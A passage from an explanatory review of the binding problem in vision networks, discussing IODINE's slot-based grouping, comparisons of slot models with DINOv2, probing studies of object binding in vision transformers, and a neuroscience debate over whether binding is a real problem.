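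The remedies differ too. Greff and colleagues wanted networks to discover objects mostly without labels and proposed architectural features to help them. AligNet depends on millions of human choices and uses ordinary vision transformers. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network's architecture has no significant effect on how well its similarities match people's. They describe their aim as "distilling human priors" into models, and their training does introduce an inductive bias in the broad sense, because it favours human-like solutions. But that bias doesn't change how information travels through the network, which was central to the 2020 argument.

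Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that hierarchical representations may emerge in a system "neither explicitly hierarchically structured nor trained explicitly on the hierarchy". The student networks never received a tree of categories, yet in their representations images of the same kind moved together and images of unrelated kinds moved apart. But the researchers also explain that the procedure puts broad structure into the training data twice, through the choice of triplets from clusters and through the teacher's judgments. The hierarchy that emerged was already implicit in human choices, and the networks had not acquired it adequately from their original training.

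This fits the view of Greff and colleagues that a network can behave as if it manipulated symbols without containing explicit ones. It also shows that a change in training can sometimes give a network structure without a change in architecture, though not that separate objects would emerge in the same way. Distances between pictures can express a hierarchy of kinds, because a group can contain smaller groups, but they do not indicate which colour belongs to which object within a picture.

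Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for context in similarity judgments or for higher-order relations, such as a kitten being to a cat what a puppy is to a dog. Both omissions matter for binding, which requires regrouping objects to suit the situation. A person might group the fox with the starfish when sorting by colour and with the cat when sorting by kind, but an AligNet student has one fixed similarity for each pair, so it cannot regroup them.

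The 2020 paper is not among the 77 references of the *Nature* version or the 89 of the preprint, and Lampinen and Greff do not mention binding or slots in their announcement. Reading AligNet as a continuation of Greff's earlier programme is therefore an interpretation. It is plausible for the general aim of making networks generalize more like people, but not for the claim that networks need separate, recombinable objects. Connecting AligNet to that claim would require testing whether AligNet students are better than the original networks at telling apart scenes that differ only in which colour goes with which object.

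## Evidence on whether object structure helps and whether it must be built in

Researchers have used slot models to test whether built-in object structure helps. They have used large vision transformers to test the stronger claim that such structure will not emerge from scale alone.

### How IODINE explains a picture

Greff's most developed attempt to build objects into a network is IODINE, introduced in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, 2019). It followed the early systems reconstruction clustering, Tagger and Neural Expectation Maximization. Greff later co-authored SAVi and SAVi++, which track objects through video.

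IODINE learns from unlabelled pictures by redrawing them. It has a fixed number of slots, each holding a list of numbers, and one decoder that it applies to every slot. The decoder turns a slot into a drawing of one object and a mask, which sets how strongly the slot claims each pixel. The masks of all the slots add up to 1 at every pixel. If slot *k* claims a share *m*ₖ of a pixel and draws it with the value μₖ, the model gives the pixel's true value *x* the probability density

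*p*(*x*) = *m*₁N(*x*; μ₁, σ²) + … + *m*ₖN(*x*; μₖ, σ²)

where the sum runs over all the slots and N(*x*; μ, σ²) is a bell curve centred on μ with a fixed width σ. The density is high as soon as one slot both claims the pixel and draws it well. Training raises it across the whole picture, while a penalty keeps the slots' contents simple.

All slots start from the same guess, and random sampling gives them slightly different contents. IODINE then repeatedly draws the picture, compares it with the original and adjusts each slot. A second network makes the adjustments, using inputs that include the direction in which each slot's drawing should change. For slot *k*, this direction is *r*ₖ(*x* − μₖ)/σ², where *r*ₖ is the slot's share of *p*(*x*).

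An invented example shows why the slots end up on different objects. Suppose a white pixel has the value 1, slot A draws it as 0.9, slot B draws it as 0.2, and σ is 0.5. The bell curve reaches 0.98 of its full height for A and 0.28 for B. If both slots have equal weight at that pixel, B's share is 0.28/(0.98 + 0.28), or 22%. Once A's weight rises to 90%, B's share drops to 3%. This reduces the pressure on B to draw that pixel, so B can describe something else. Statisticians call this "explaining away". In one example from the paper, two slots began with the same large cylinder and settled on different objects.

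### What IODINE could and could not do

IODINE's grouping scored 0.99 out of 1 on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. On flat coloured shapes it scored 0.77, below the 0.90 scored by another model, MONet.

Greff and colleagues tested IODINE's generalization in two ways. They trained it with seven slots on scenes of three to six objects, then tested it with 11 slots on scenes of up to nine objects, and its grouping was only slightly worse. They also trained it on scenes that included spheres and green objects but no green spheres, and it could still represent a green sphere. This is the visual equivalent of the "brown cat" example, but the evidence is a single picture, without a score.

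These results depended on the number of slots used in training and on the decoder, not just on having slots. A version trained with only three or five slots learned to put several objects in one slot, and adding slots at test time did not fix this. Replacing the decoder with a more conventional one cut the CLEVR score from 0.99 to 0.67.

IODINE also failed on realistic pictures. After training on ImageNet photographs, it grouped regions of similar colour. It also mostly missed handwritten digits with textured surfaces. Greff describes other limits in his thesis. Memory use during training grows with the number of slots and the number of rounds, so a 12-gigabyte graphics card could handle at most 16 frames of video in batches of four. The model treats objects as independent, which he calls unrealistic in many cases. He also wanted to replace the single level of grouping that his methods assumed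 with a hierarchy.

### Slots against large pretrained networks

Early independent tests of slot models gave mixed results. Andrea Dittadi and colleagues reported in 2022 that the models coped well with unfamiliar changes to a single object, but less reliably with changes that affected the whole picture. In 2024, Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that slot models could separate unfamiliar objects but struggled with harder questions about relations between them. Also in 2024, Milton Montero and colleagues found that a simple slot model was better than a model without slots at redrawing an object with unfamiliar properties.

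Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, testing slots against DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, large pretrained networks that people use in practice. They generated pictures in the style of three existing datasets and reserved some combinations of properties, such as a particular shape in a particular material, for the test. The "easy" training sets contained many of the remaining combinations and the "hard" ones few (in CLEVRTex, for example, 80% and 20% of all possible objects).

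DINOv2 represents each picture as 256 patches of 384 numbers each. The slot version compresses these into seven slots of 256 numbers each, and learns to do so by reconstructing DINOv2's features. A separate network takes either the patches or the slots as input and answers questions about the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about unseen combinations for two-layer and five-layer versions of this network.

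| Training set | Small reader, patches | Small reader, slots | Larger reader, patches | Larger reader, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
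| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

With the small reader, slots did better than patches in eight of nine cases. With the larger reader, patches did better on all three easy sets, and the slots' advantage on the hard sets shrank to between 0 and 0.4 percentage points. Slots also helped with fewer training pictures. On the easy MOVi-C set, patches overtook slots only with the larger reader and all 40,000 pictures.

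Dividing a scene into objects makes its contents easier for a limited network to use, and not just because the description is shorter. On the medium CLEVRTex set, the small reader gained 12.3 points with slots but lost 4.8 when Kapl and colleagues compressed the patches to seven units by another method. The variety of the training data made a much bigger difference. With the larger reader, DINOv2's patches scored 30 points more after training on the easy CLEVRTex set than after training on the hard one.

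Kapl and colleagues also gave the reader model a perfect list of every visible object's properties. It answered almost every question about unseen CLEVRTex combinations after training on the easy set, but struggled to reach 80% after training on the hard one. Perfect object representations were not enough because the model still had to learn to treat the properties as interchangeable. This fits the 2020 paper's view of composition as a separate problem, but it also means that solving segregation and representation would not by itself give a network systematic generalization.

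### The case for scale

The best argument for doing without slots is that training can reward a network for representing objects even without them. A network that has to recognize the same scene in two differently cropped pictures benefits from representing which parts belong together, and a vision transformer can learn to do this through attention. The more varied the pictures, the less often a shortcut such as background colour works, and the more useful it is to represent objects. Slots restrict the network in advance to one way of dividing a scene, and they have been hard to scale. IODINE could not find objects in ImageNet photographs, and the slot models in the 2026 comparison relied on features that DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 had already learned without slots.

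However, Kapl and colleagues cite earlier studies in which large pretrained networks were still less accurate on unseen combinations, and their accuracy depended on how often concepts had appeared in training. So with scale, a network may learn to separate objects without learning to recombine them freely.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Yihao Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a trained network's internal activity, to predict whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. Their best probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other. To see why multiplication helps, suppose that one number in the representation is +1 for patches of one object and −1 for patches of another. The product of two patches' numbers is +1 if they belong together and −1 if they don't. Their sum is 2 or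 −2 if they belong together and 0 if they don't, so a probe that only adds cannot separate the two cases with a single cutoff. Attention also multiplies features of two patches, so the network itself could in principle use this signal.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. These results come from the best layer of each network.

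| Network | How it trained | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | matching altered views of a picture | 86.7% |
| DINOv2-Base | same | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Large | same | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | same | 88.8% |
| ImageNet classifier (ViT-L) | labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | captions | 82.9% |
| MAE (ViT-L) | filling in missing patches | 76.3% |

Size explains little of the variation. The largest DINOv2 did slightly worse than the second largest, while networks of the same general size and design ranged from 76.3% to 90.2%. Attention alone is therefore not enough for a strong signal. The kind of training appears to matter more than size, although the networks also learned from different sets of images. MAE's result fits poorly with Greff's definition of an object as a group of parts that predict one another, because MAE trains on that kind of prediction and still had the weakest signal.

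DINOv2's middle layers also distinguished between two identical red cars in the same picture, so the signal reflected more than visual similarity between patches. Its later layers increasingly grouped the red cars together, so a system that reads only the final layer may recognize the category without distinguishing individual objects.

Li and colleagues tested whether the binding signal matters by shuffling it among the patches of each picture and retraining the part of the system that outlines objects. The overlap between its outlines of individual objects and the true ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Supplying the true grouping instead raised the overlap to 37.0%. Shuffling also made DINOv2 worse at its original training task. These results suggest that the network uses the signal, provided the probe cleanly separated binding from everything else in the patches. Li and colleagues say they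 have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, looked for the mechanism. They trained similar probes on pictures of two identical blobs, so that colour and shape could not give the answer. Across seven vision transformers, the probes generally did better on whole blobs than on blobs whose patches had been rotated or rearranged to break the outline. Some attention heads, the units that carry out attention, responded most strongly when an edge continued smoothly from one patch to the next. Switching off the five most sensitive heads generally reduced the probes' performance more on whole blobs than on broken ones, and the effect was often more selective than that of switching off random heads. The probes still did far better than chance on broken outlines, so the networks also use other cues, such as how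 close the patches are. Psychologists proposed continuity and closeness as grouping principles for human vision a century ago, and these networks learned to use both without slots.

### From grouping patches to binding features

Grouping patches solves only part of the binding problem. A network could trace the outlines of an apple and a pear perfectly and still fail to record that the apple is the red one. It also has to combine each fruit's colour and shape in a form that later stages can use.

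Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure this kind of binding in bits. They compare how uncertain an observer is about which objects are present, given only a list of the features in the scene, with how uncertain the observer is after also seeing the network's representation *Z*. In symbols, the binding information beyond the features is

*B* = *H*(*O* | *F*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*, *F*)

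where *H* is uncertainty, *O* is the list of objects and *F* the list of features. Take a scene with one apple and one pear, one of them red and the other green. If both arrangements are equally likely, the features leave one bit of uncertainty. The four-unit code from the fruit example removes none of it, and two slots remove all of it.

The main test used artificial pictures, each with 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. The features left about 33 bits of uncertainty. A vision transformer usually produces one summary of the whole picture as well as a representation of each patch. In DINOv2-Large, the best probe recovered 13.9 bits (42.4%) from the summary, while a probe on the full set of patches recovered 31 bits (94.1%).

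The patches may succeed partly because of location. The objects did not overlap, and the probe nearly always attended most to a patch on the relevant object, where colour and shape are found together. The local detectors of convolutional networks benefit in the same way. In CLEVR scenes, where objects can hide one another, lowering the camera to increase overlap reduced the recovered share from 58.7% to 45.0%. That test used the summary and an average of the patches, so it does not show how well the full set of patches would have performed.

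A probe that only adds up features recovered less than 1% of the binding information from the summary, while one that multiplies them recovered 37.9%. Huang and colleagues then made the probes for all red objects share one description of "red", and did the same for every other colour and shape. This lost only 2.4 bits. The network therefore seems to represent red in much the same way for squares and circles, which is a limited version of the common format that Greff wanted from slots.

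A probe can read information that the network itself never uses. The original picture is the clearest example. Its pixels determine every object, so by this definition it contains all of the binding information, but nobody would say that a picture has solved the binding problem. A powerful probe may likewise work out the answer itself from raw information in the representation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the network's later stages may have no access to what their probes find. To show that a network uses the information, researchers must change it and observe a change in behaviour. Li and colleagues did this for patches, but Huang and colleagues did not do it for colour and shape.

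Errors in multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, might reveal whether networks use the information that probes can extract from them. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which such models confused the features of neighbouring objects, but did so much less when the researchers cut the picture into separate images. This suggests that the errors came from interference between objects rather than an inability to recognise each object's features. But the models in those studies are several generations old, so the errors are not evidence about systems in late 2026.

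### The objection that there is no binding problem

Some neuroscientists think the binding problem rests on a mistake. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that it arises only if the brain first processes colour, shape and motion separately and then has to reunite them. They cite recordings in which the same brain cells respond to several features at once, and their own study of more than 300 stroke patients, which found no consistent link between damage to supposedly specialized regions and the loss of particular features. In natural scenes, features occur in predictable combinations, such as the round shape, red colour and smooth skin of an apple, and they propose that the brain represents these combinations directly. They add that deep neural networks "do not suffer from the binding problem" because they never separate the features.

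This explains familiar objects better than unfamiliar ones. Systematic generalization requires handling new combinations, and a system that relies on past co-occurrence has the least information about those. Scholte and de Haan themselves list as an open question how networks generalize to new situations without needing a unit for every combination. They also accept that current networks cannot keep a stable representation of an object that passes out of sight. DINOv2's summary loses more than half of the information about which colour goes with which shape, which should not happen if networks avoided the problem altogether.

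Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies with illusions in which people combine features wrongly. In one, red and green dots drift in opposite directions in the centre of a display, and the pairing of colour and direction is reversed at the edges. People who look at the centre see the dots at the edges with the centre's pairing. Scholte and de Haan had attributed such errors mainly to brief displays of arbitrary combinations. This illusion persists while people watch, which counts against brevity as the explanation, though the dots are an artificial stimulus. Arnold also points out that the stroke study did link some losses of motion perception to damage in two specific regions.

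Pieter Roelfsema and Thomas Serre also objected, arguing in the letter *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2026) that seeing coherent objects generally requires the brain to bind features across separate maps. In their reply, also titled *Beyond binding* (2026), Scholte and de Haan still reject separate maps but agree that explicit binding becomes necessary when objects are hidden, camouflaged or crowded together, or when a task involves relations between them. Greff's examples, such as the camouflaged geckos and the weighed shapes, are mostly of this kind.
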